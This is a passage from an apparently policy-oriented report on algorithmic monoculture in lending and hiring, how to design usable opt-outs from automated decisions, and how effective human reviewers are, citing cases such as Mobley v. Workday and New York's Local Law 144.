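| Scores in use among the five lenders | Chance that all five reject a creditworthy applicant | Expected number among 6,000 |
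|---|---:|---:|
| Five independent scores | 1 in 100,000 | 0.06 |
| Two independent scores | 1 in 100 | 60 |
| One shared score | 1 in 10 | 600 |

The test should therefore count independent scores rather than lenders. Even separately built models are rarely independent, because they often use the same credit file. All five lenders could reject the woman whose file lists a stranger's default, even if no two of their models shared any code.

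A regulator with access to several lenders' records can test this directly by taking creditworthy people whom one lender rejected and counting how many a second lender also rejected. The second lender is a real alternative if it rejected about 10% of them, but if it rejected 80%, most of them would gain nothing by applying there. It is hard to know who was creditworthy, though. The regulator would have to rely largely on people who got a loan somewhere and repaid it, which leaves out those whom every lender refused.

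Firms can have good reasons to choose the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that hire one candidate each, in random order. Each can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one that both can share. Under some conditions, each firm prefers the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they would hire better people if each used its own. This is because the second firm would then judge the remaining candidates independently instead of repeating the first firm's mistakes.

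*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) asked whether monoculture leads to "outcome homogenization", where the same people get the same result everywhere. The best evidence so far comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics normally built a separate model for each client's job, training it on how at least 50 current employees had played the games. Its models recommended against 41.8% of applications, and employers usually rejected those applicants.

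Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected about 10% for all four. Among those who applied for ten, they rejected 4% for all ten. If every decision had been independent at the average rejection rate, those figures would have been about 3% and one in 6,000. This comparison is rough because some jobs are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found more people rejected for every position than chance would produce.

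They then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them, but would still have to find the jobs those models screened for. When the simulation limited people to jobs that applicants like them had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets the applicant to a human recruiter, so getting an interview would take more applications.

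The study doesn't show how many of these rejections were mistakes. Someone who lacks the aptitude for a type of work may deserve rejection from all ten jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance. They argue that the pattern is distinctive because the results of an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, were close to what independent decisions would produce. But the applications in that experiment were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Human recruiters who noticed those differences would also tend to reject the same people, so part of the gap between the two datasets may come from differences in ability rather than from the shared vendor.

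### The case that monoculture is less serious

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mostly misplaced. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Even with a shared ranking, rejection by one employer does not mean rejection by all. Once the first firm's choice stops looking, the runner-up becomes the top candidate at the second firm.

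This reply is strong where the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that monoculture increases exclusion if every firm accepts anyone above a fixed score, but they find that assumption unrealistic for jobs because it implies that varied algorithms create extra vacancies. The assumption is much more realistic for loans, because a lender with money available can approve everyone above its cut-off, and refusing one creditworthy applicant does not free a loan for another. Monoculture is therefore probably a greater threat to exit in credit than in hiring.

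Hedden and Raghavan also consider the complaint that people can't improve their chances if one firm forwards their scores to the next. They reply that this describes a caricature, since a sensible algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. Pymetrics came close to the caricature by storing an applicant's game results and reusing them for any other job she applied for through the company within 330 days. An applicant who played badly because she was ill had to wait almost a year to try again.

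Another recent paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. But an exit test checks whether a particular applicant has somewhere else to go, and an applicant could have nowhere to go even when overall welfare is high. Hedden and Raghavan retell Cathy O'Neil's story of Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently picked up on a mental health condition.

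A shared system does have one advantage for people in Behm's position. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when it comes from one algorithm than from dozens.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing how much of this an applicant can prove. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use it and got none of them. The rejections often came within minutes, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday itself, alleging that its AI tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

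In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats the recommendation system as a single alleged policy affecting all of them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its results. The judge was assessing allegations at that stage, not evidence. More than 15,000 people have since joined the claim.

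Sellers reports that on 22 June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software counts signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, against applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of developments in the case, records that Workday failed in July to get permission for an early appeal. It also lists a 1 June ruling that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data. That ruling is discouraging for anybody attempting the third step of the exit test, because even people who sue a vendor may be unable to see its tests.

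On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse a wider class action, which it said could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. More than 11,500 organisations use the software, but Workday argues that they do not share one system making one kind of decision. The three features in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Of the employers in the plaintiffs' statements, Workday counts 112 that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. It says applicants describe the same rejection or silence from both groups.

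If Workday's count is right, fewer than one in five of these employers had a disputed feature switched on, so a long run of rejections through Workday's pages is weak evidence that the employers shared a model. The count does not rule out discrimination by the features at the other 112, because most job applications get no reply, and the reasons can differ between firms. Sellers cites court filings that say about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools, but that figure doesn't show how many an AI feature had scored. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

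A tester can learn little from the vendor's name on the application page about which AI is assessing applicants. Mobley alleges in his complaint that Workday's platform also integrates pymetrics, and Workday told the court that the connector involved only gives employers access to other companies' AI. An employer should have to disclose which features it has switched on, who built the model, whether the vendor trained it on data about that employer's staff, and whether it reuses results from earlier applications.

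### Taking data and ratings along

If the test shows that people stay because moving is too difficult, lawmakers can try to make it easier. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to an organisation in a machine-readable format, and have it sent straight to another organisation where this is technically feasible. This right covers only automated processing based on consent or a contract. Under the Working Party's guidelines, "provided" data includes what a service records about someone's activity but not the conclusions it draws from those records, such as a credit score. A driver can therefore take her trip history with her. It is less clear whether she can take her ratings, since the platform can argue that her passengers provided them.

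The Platform Work Directive addresses that problem in Article 9, which gives platform workers a right to take data generated through their work, expressly including ratings and reviews. The platform must send that data to a third party on request. Like the directive's other rights, this one depends on national laws. The Digital Markets Act goes further for the very largest platforms, called gatekeepers, whose users can demand continuous, real-time access to data they have provided or generated. But the act does little for the driver, because none of the six companies that the European Commission first named as gatekeepers in 2023 was a ride-hailing firm.

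Exporting data helps only if the recipient can use them. When Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson sent 230 portability requests to a wide range of organisations soon after the GDPR took effect, they received files in very different formats, some of which did not meet the regulation's requirements. The Platform Work Directive requires the old platform to send the driver's ratings but doesn't require the new one to honour them. If the new platform gave them full credit, she would gain from the first month, but if it gave them half their value, she would still lose €750 and need seven and a half months to recover it.

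Portable ratings may also harm people whose ratings are poor or unfair. A driver with a low score would prefer to start again, and she can if transferring ratings is voluntary. But once good drivers routinely bring their ratings, a platform may distrust those who bring none. Regulators could limit this harm by forbidding platforms to require imported ratings, or by letting old ratings expire.

Interoperability lets people leave a service and still reach those who remain on it. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to offer this when a competitor asks for it. WhatsApp announced its first two European partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. A user can now in principle leave WhatsApp and keep in touch with friends there, but only by joining one of these two little-known apps. The act does not require interoperability of social networks, so someone who dislikes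 how a network ranks posts must still either accept the ranking or lose her contacts there.

These measures don't help much when the new decision-maker uses the same score as the old one. Pymetrics already moved people's game results from one employer to the next, which saved applicants from playing the games again but also carried over bad results. A rejected borrower who took her complete financial history to four more lenders would be refused by all of them if they bought the same score that led the first lender to reject her.

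A creditworthy applicant rejected because of a score that five lenders share needs some variation in their decisions. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose argument Hedden and Raghavan discuss, favours having individual firms add some randomness to their screening. Suppose each lender sent a random fifth of its rejected applicants to a loan officer, who approved half of the creditworthy ones. She would then have about a 41% chance of getting a loan from at least one lender. The officers would also approve some people who could not repay, so lenders would probably accept such a lottery only for smaller loans. If the problem is a stranger's default on her credit file, correcting the file at the credit agency is cheaper and fixes the problem for all five lenders.

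## Designing an opt-out that people can use

An applicant gains little by leaving a lender if every other lender she could go to buys the same score. An advance opt-out could still get her a human decision from the lender she has chosen, but only if she learns of it in time and can use it without being put at a disadvantage. Each request takes staff time, so the organisation has little reason to make requests easy. A drafter should therefore settle the main design choices in the rule itself.

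### Giving notice

Early notice gives people time to think or take advice, and gives the organisation time to find staff. But people forget early notices, and a compulsory waiting period delays everyone who is content with an automated decision. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets a long notice period, requiring employers to tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated tool to screen them.

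The ten days can pass before a candidate has seen the job. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), accepts a general notice on the employment pages of the employer's website. Ten business days after posting it, the employer can start scoring applicants for any job, including jobs it advertises later. Someone who applies a month later might get a score within minutes without having seen the notice.

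A better design puts the notice on the application form, just before the applicant submits her data, and lets her change her mind until the system runs. Where software evaluates people continuously, such as to allocate shifts, the employer should repeat the notice periodically, because a new employee cannot yet know how the software will affect her.

The notice also has to help people choose. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the New York law, found only three notices that mentioned what types of data the tools used. The law requires employers to publish an audit of their tool for racial and gender bias, but a job seeker who reads it can't tell whether a human recruiter would be more biased. The study therefore proposes that employers also report on the human alternative.

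On the other hand, long notices go unread. *Null Compliance* cites research estimating that people would need hundreds of hours a year to read the privacy information that companies give them. The first screen should therefore contain only what someone needs in order to choose, with a link to the rest. The hypothetical lender could write:

> Software decides most applications within a minute. It refuses about one in ten people who could repay. You can ask a loan officer to decide instead, which takes up to two working days. Asking will not count against you or change your interest rate.

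Once the lender has measured how often its loan officers wrongly refuse people, it should add that figure.

### New York City's Local Law 144

A more basic weakness of the New York notice is that the employer can refuse the request. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the notice to explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation under other laws, "if available", but explicitly does not require employers to provide an alternative process. A disabled candidate may have a right to an accommodation under disability law, but other candidates generally have only a right to ask. The law firm DLA Piper describes the notice as telling people of their right to "opt out", which overstates what most of them get.

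A notice without an alternative can still be somewhat useful, because a candidate who dislikes the tool can apply elsewhere. It also spares small employers from running a second process. But candidates can act on a notice only if they find it, and employers have considerable freedom to decide that they don't have to give one. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would have to tell applicants.

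In autumn 2023, 155 students working on *Null Compliance* searched for notices and audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. On average they clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent to applicants by email.

A missing notice did not prove a violation either, since the employer might not have used a tool the law covers. The study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered its follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Little had changed a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit available in early November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

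In the most recent official assessment, a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When auditors rang the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

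DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* reported that the department had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on areas including algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement should produce more notices, but it cannot give most candidates a human alternative because the rule does not require one.

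### Choosing the default

An organisation can let an AI system decide unless a person objects, or have a human decide unless the person agrees to an automated decision. It can also ask everyone to choose, with neither option preselected.

Defaults can have large effects even when people can easily change them. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea showed this in a 2001 study of an American company's retirement savings plan. Fewer than half of recent employees joined when they had to sign up, but 86% took part once the company enrolled new staff automatically and let them opt out. People readily postpone decisions about retirement saving, so defaults could have a smaller effect on loan applications. But a borrower in a hurry is also likely to accept the default.

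A machine default is cheap and fast, and it suits people who trust algorithms more than humans. However, it doesn't protect people who don't read the notice or don't understand what they are accepting. A human default does, but if most of the hypothetical lender's 10,000 applicants kept it, the lender would need about as many staff as if machine decisions were banned.

Asking everyone to choose adds a click to every application, and some people will choose more or less at random. But the lender learns what applicants want when neither answer is easier to give. This seems best for applicants with almost no borrowing history, because their files give the machine the least information. For minor decisions, making the machine the default and showing the alternative clearly is probably enough.

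There is little evidence on how many people use such options, and what exists is worrying for systems that make the machine's decision the default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) draws on internal data from Meta and TikTok disclosed in American lawsuits. Very few minors used key safety features such as screen-time tools and break reminders, with use below 2% for many of them. Internal documents suggest that the design of these features may have made them less effective.

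Many teenagers may not want a reminder to stop scrolling, so these figures do not predict how many borrowers would ask for a loan officer. But they show that an organisation proves little by pointing out that an option exists. The job seekers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues valued an opt-out that was free and in plain view, but real applicants might value it just as much and still never use it.

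### Counting the steps

Even one extra click can deter people from opting out. In an experiment with cookie notices, published in 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Finding the right page can be a larger obstacle. The same year, Consumer Reports had volunteers ask data brokers in California to stop selling their data. On about four in ten of the brokers' sites, at least one of three testers could not find the opt-out link.

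Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The paper *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that recommender systems also select ads, so users should be able to turn off profiling for ads too.

Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) said Meta had hidden it behind a logo. Users who chose this feed also lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the app went back to the profiled feed whenever a user closed the app. Bits of Freedom complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025, failed to reach a settlement with Meta, and then sued in Amsterdam.

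On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep users' choice of feed when they move around the platform or reopen it, and to make the other feed directly and easily accessible. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's finding that making users choose "again and again" leads to "choice fatigue". The court pointed to the platforms' own comments sections as a model, where users can press "For you" or "Latest". Meta had argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It introduced them for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

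The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. It allowed designs that were not the most prominent possible. For example, it accepted a small downward arrow on Instagram's iPhone app as a clear enough route to the other feed, because people commonly understand that symbol as opening a menu. Meta still denies breaking the law and, Fabbri reports, has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

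The appeal judges did not decide whether a platform may take features away from people who opt out, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a legal claim to that complaint. Drafters should address this explicitly, because even a one-click opt-out is poor if users then have to search for their messages.

It is also unclear how many people use these feeds. In August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for a contractor to help it find out, among other things, how often users switch. The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed* reports a poll, commissioned by campaigners, in which 55% of EU residents said they were uncomfortable with behavioural profiling. Some of them might not switch, though, because they might like the alternative even less.

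On some services it is hard to say what the alternative should be. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) observes that date order makes little sense on YouTube, Netflix or Amazon, and suggests an option that personalises results using only what people explicitly ask for. The alternative is easier to specify for a lender, which can have a loan officer read the same documents. The rule should always describe the alternative, so that an organisation can't meet its duty by offering something nobody would want.

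Some friction is justified. A confirmation screen prevents accidental requests, and an identity check stops a stranger from redirecting someone's application. But an applicant has normally identified herself already, so asking for a loan officer should take no more steps than continuing with the machine. New York businesses already face a similar standard for subscriptions. WilmerHale advises them that customers must be able to cancel as easily as they signed up.

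### Waiting for the answer

An opt-out needs two deadlines. The organisation should stop the automated decision as soon as it receives the request, and a human should decide while the result is still useful. A longer second deadline gives staff time to ask for missing documents and think about unusual cases, but a borrower may lose a flat to another buyer while waiting. A shorter one reduces that risk but can push staff into copying whatever score they can find.

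It makes sense to base the second deadline on what the person stands to lose. A lender could promise an answer within two working days of receiving all the documents. An employer could promise not to close the shortlist until it has considered everyone who opted out, which matters more to those applicants than the number of days.

The rule must also specify what happens if the organisation misses its deadline. Automatically sending the case back to the AI system would reward the organisation for delaying, while automatic approval could force a lender to make loans that people cannot repay. The applicant should be able to choose between waiting longer and returning to the AI system, and the regulator should be able to fine organisations that are repeatedly late.

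### Keeping or deleting the data

After the decision, the lender holds a record that the applicant opted out of the AI system. Deleting the record would prevent later misuse, but it would also destroy the evidence a regulator needs to check whether people who opted out fared worse.

The lender also has to decide whether to use these people's repayment histories to train its model. If people with unusual files opt out and the lender excludes their histories, the model will remain poor at predicting whether similar applicants will repay, although including them may seem to defeat the purpose of opting out.

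One solution is to store the opt-out record separately, where auditors can see it but loan officers and model developers cannot, and to delete it after a fixed period. The lender could then ask borrowers whether it may use their repayment history, without the opt-out record, to improve the system. The lender should not carry the choice over to the next application without telling the applicant, who may by then prefer a quick answer. A feed is different because people return to it every day, and the Dutch court objected to making them choose again each time.

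### When opting out counts against people

If people who opt out of a decision by an AI system seem more likely to default, lenders may treat opting out as a bad sign. This is called adverse inference, and it can drive nearly everyone back to the AI system.

Suppose five applicants each want to borrow €10,000 for a year. Their risks of default are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and the lender charges €100 for each percentage point of risk to cover its expected losses. The machine measures these risks correctly, and the applicants know their own. All five opt out, and the lender charges each of them for the group's average risk of 6% instead of assessing them individually.

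| Round | Risks of those who have opted out | Average risk | Charge | Who returns to the machine |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 6% | €600 | 2% and 4% |
| 2 | 6%, 8%, 10% | 8% | €800 | 6% |
| 3 | 8%, 10% | 9% | €900 | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | €1,000 | Nobody |

The safest applicant would pay €200 if the machine decided, so she has no reason to opt out and pay €600. When she and the 4% applicant leave the opt-out group, the average risk of those remaining rises to 8%, so the 6% applicant leaves too. Eventually only the riskiest applicant remains, and the lender is correct to assume that anyone who opts out is a bad risk.

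Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981 for sellers who could reveal the quality of their goods but chose not to. But in a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that unravelling was incomplete because participants were not suspicious enough of others who withheld information. A lender with years of repayment records would be harder to fool, because its model could use them to estimate the default rate among people who opt out.

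The example also assumes that the machine is right about everyone. Suppose the 2% applicant has a stranger's default on her file and the machine puts her risk at 12%. She now has a reason to stay out. The 4% applicant leaves first, then the 6% applicant, and the process stops with three applicants whose average risk is about 6.7%. The 2% applicant pays about €667, well below the machine's €1,200 but more than three times the €200 that a careful reading of her file would justify. The 8% and 10% applicants also pay less than the machine would charge them, partly at her expense.

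If a loan officer assessed each person's risk accurately, all five would pay for their own risk and the unravelling would not start. But loan officers can also be suspicious of people who opt out, so the rule itself needs to protect those people.

### Rules against penalties

A drafter could include four prohibitions. An organisation may not:

- use the choice to opt out, or anything that reveals it, as data in a decision or a model, or pass it to anyone else for that purpose;
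- charge people who opt out a higher price or offer them worse terms because of it;
- put them further back in the queue for a limited opportunity;
- retaliate against them in any other way, for example by giving an employee worse shifts.

The first prohibition has to cover indirect signs, because a model could use a missing score or the loan officer's name to identify people who opted out. Lenders may object to losing a fact that helps to predict default, but the law already makes them ignore some such facts. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants for exercising in good faith their rights under federal consumer credit law. California's privacy law also prohibits retaliation against people who use their rights under it, including employees and job applicants.

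If the lender can't charge more for human decisions, its other customers pay for them. If each decision takes 20 minutes and staff cost €30 an hour, a decision costs €10. With 500 requests a month, the lender would spend €5,000, or about 70 cents for each of the 7,000 loans it approves. If half of all applicants opted out, the cost would rise to about €7 per loan, which is small for a car loan but could matter for a loan of €100.

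Waiting times are harder to equalise, because no loan officer can answer an application within a minute. The lender can at least hold the interest rate that applied on the day of the application, and an employer can consider the people who opted out before it fills a post.

Retaliation at work is hard to prove because managers have many reasons for changing shifts. A rule could require the employer to justify any substantial cut to an employee's hours in the three months after that employee opts out. Managers might find this a burden when demand falls, but they could justify the cut by showing that other employees' hours fell too.

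### Signs of failure

A supervisor can check whether an opt-out works without waiting for someone to bring a case. The figures below are examples for the hypothetical lender.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero take-up | 12 requests from 10,000 applicants | People prefer the machine | Ask a random group to choose, with neither option selected |
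| Abandoned requests | 350 of the 500 people who start a request do not finish it | They read the details and changed their minds | Find the screen where they stop |
| Slow answers | Half the decisions arrive after the deadline | Applicants sent incomplete documents | Count only the days when the lender had everything it needed |
| Worse outcomes | The lender approves 50% of those who opt out and 70% of the rest | Riskier people opt out more often | Compare groups that received different invitations at random |

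If 15% of the random group choose a loan officer when the form asks them directly, the lender can no longer claim that it received only 12 requests because people prefer automated decisions.

Worse outcomes take more work to interpret. Suppose the lender shows half its applicants, chosen at random, a prominent invitation to opt out. In that half, 12% opt out and the lender approves 69% of applicants. In the other half, 2% opt out and it approves 70%. The invitation moved an extra 10% of applicants to the human route and lowered approvals by one percentage point, so those extra applicants were about 10 points less likely to get a loan than if the machine had decided. With 10,000 applicants, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance, but a year's 120,000 would be enough to detect it. The supervisor would then have to find out whether the loan officers were penalising people or correctly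 refusing loans that the machine would have approved.

A low number of complaints is poor evidence that an opt-out works, particularly where most calls about it never reach the right office, as in New York. A supervisor should also make test requests, including on a phone and in the languages that applicants use, and record how long it takes to reach someone who can decide.

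## Providing a human who can decide

An applicant who opts out or appeals reaches a member of staff. If that employee has three minutes for the file, sees the machine's refusal before anything else and works for a manager who dislikes reversals, they will probably uphold the refusal. Most laws describe the reviewer in a sentence or two. Regulators' guidance is more detailed, and experiments have shown several ways reviewers fail.

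### What the reviewer needs

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), British draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says that when someone requests a review of a decision, the reviewer should reconsider the case before the new decision takes effect, have the authority to change the result, understand the system's limits and risks, and consider the data behind the original decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets almost the same criteria for staff who take part before a decision. It expects them to meet those criteria in every case, so if recruiters check only one rejection in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated.

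The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on this guidance on 29 May, and Hogan Lovells expected the final version in the summer. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Since the wording may change, a drafter should write the criteria into the rule or contract instead of referring to the draft.

Authority to overturn decisions achieves little if reviewers get into trouble for using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that affected the help they got. Advisers could change the category, but according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, their handbook warned that the system recorded every change. A trainer also told staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they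 would have to explain themselves. The Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported that advisers changed fewer than 1% of profiles. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* also blames heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines. Organisations can remove some of the pressure by requiring reviewers to give equally full reasons whether they uphold or overturn a decision.

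A competent reviewer knows how to make the decision and, at least roughly, how the algorithm makes it. The Dutch authority suggests asking whether the reviewer could decide the case without the algorithm. This question is useful when choosing staff, because someone who has only ever approved or rejected scores may not be able to do this. If one person cannot master both the subject and the software, the authority suggests using a team.

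Neither regulator sets a minimum review time, since a suitable time depends on the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) instead recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during reviews in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). A minimum target, such as 30 cases a day, encourages reviewers to agree with the machine, because that is usually the quickest way to meet the target. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists manageable workloads among the requirements in the final Dutch guidance, which the authority published in July 2025.

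A reviewer's access to the facts can decide a case by itself. The ICO wants reviewers to have the "original facts" as well as the data the system used, plus anything the person sends in. If the reviewer for the woman with a stranger's default on her credit file sees only the system's data, they will see a default and refuse her again, whereas the original loan agreement would show somebody else's date of birth. The Dutch authority gives similar examples, such as a misplaced comma that makes a payment look fraudulent, or an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected.

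The reviewer also needs the model's reasons. If she knows that a default was the main reason for a refusal, she knows which document to ask for. The EDPS checklist recommends a plain-language explanation of the reasoning and a confidence score for each output. She should treat the score with caution, because it can be high even when the debts in the file belong to someone else.

The ICO's list does not include independence from the first decision. The EDPS comes closer, recommending that at least two people independently check decisions with legal or other serious effects, and that the organisation have a procedure for settling disagreements. For smaller decisions, one reviewer may be enough if she did not sign the original refusal and does not report to anyone whose bonus depends on upholding it. The Dutch authority describes an intermediary that handles claims for insurers and tells its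 assessors not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. Even with all the time and training they need, those assessors might not give policyholders a fair review.

Many employers have not yet chosen reviewers. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. EU employers can expect similar scrutiny. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment as the subject of their joint enforcement work in 2027.

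### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. The policies assume people can do this effectively, but Green found that the evidence mostly suggests they can't. People follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning do not reliably help. Green adds that requiring oversight can make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, while leaving front-line staff to take the blame for its errors. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before using the algorithm.

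Policymakers have not generally taken that advice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) say there is little empirical understanding of how such arrangements work in real conditions, so much of what follows comes from experiments.

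Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, affects experts as well as beginners. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did considerably better with wrong suggestions, but still classified only 46% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

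Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people defer to algorithms in particular or to advice in general. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made simulated personnel decisions about teachers, with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any experiment. This does not show that reviewers judge independently, because a colleague's note recommending refusal could mislead them as much as an algorithm's score.

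In the 904-person experiment, participants also followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, a pattern called selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in wrongly accusing parents of childcare benefit fraud. If that explanation is right, awareness of a specific danger can change how officials use advice, although the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

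A chance to correct the machine may even make results worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people online complete a prediction task, choosing a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate participant. Some had to accept the recommendation, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust the recommendation raised this by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, and the final decisions were less accurate than they would have been without the human. Sele and Chugunova caution that the balance between uptake and accuracy depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether the reviewer can make sense of the inputs.

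Experiments with language models have produced similar results. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI, whose racial preferences were modelled on those of real systems. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants picked candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. A rejected candidate who appealed to these participants would have gained little from human review.

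Training in AI may not stop people from being misled by its mistakes. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training, ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. The doctors who saw sound advice scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in the trial, but people may find it harder to stay alert for rarer ones.

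Real reviewers have done better in at least one case. Green discusses a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, they had the caller's account and the family's records to compare with the score.

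Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 analysis of 106 experiments supports this explanation to some extent. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the combination tended to outperform both. An organisation should therefore direct its reviewers to the parts of a case where they have better information than the system, especially the facts, and be more cautious about letting them replace its prediction with their own.

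### What rejected people want from a review

Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In written comments, they associated a fair review with being properly understood and treated with dignity, but also with a better chance of winning.

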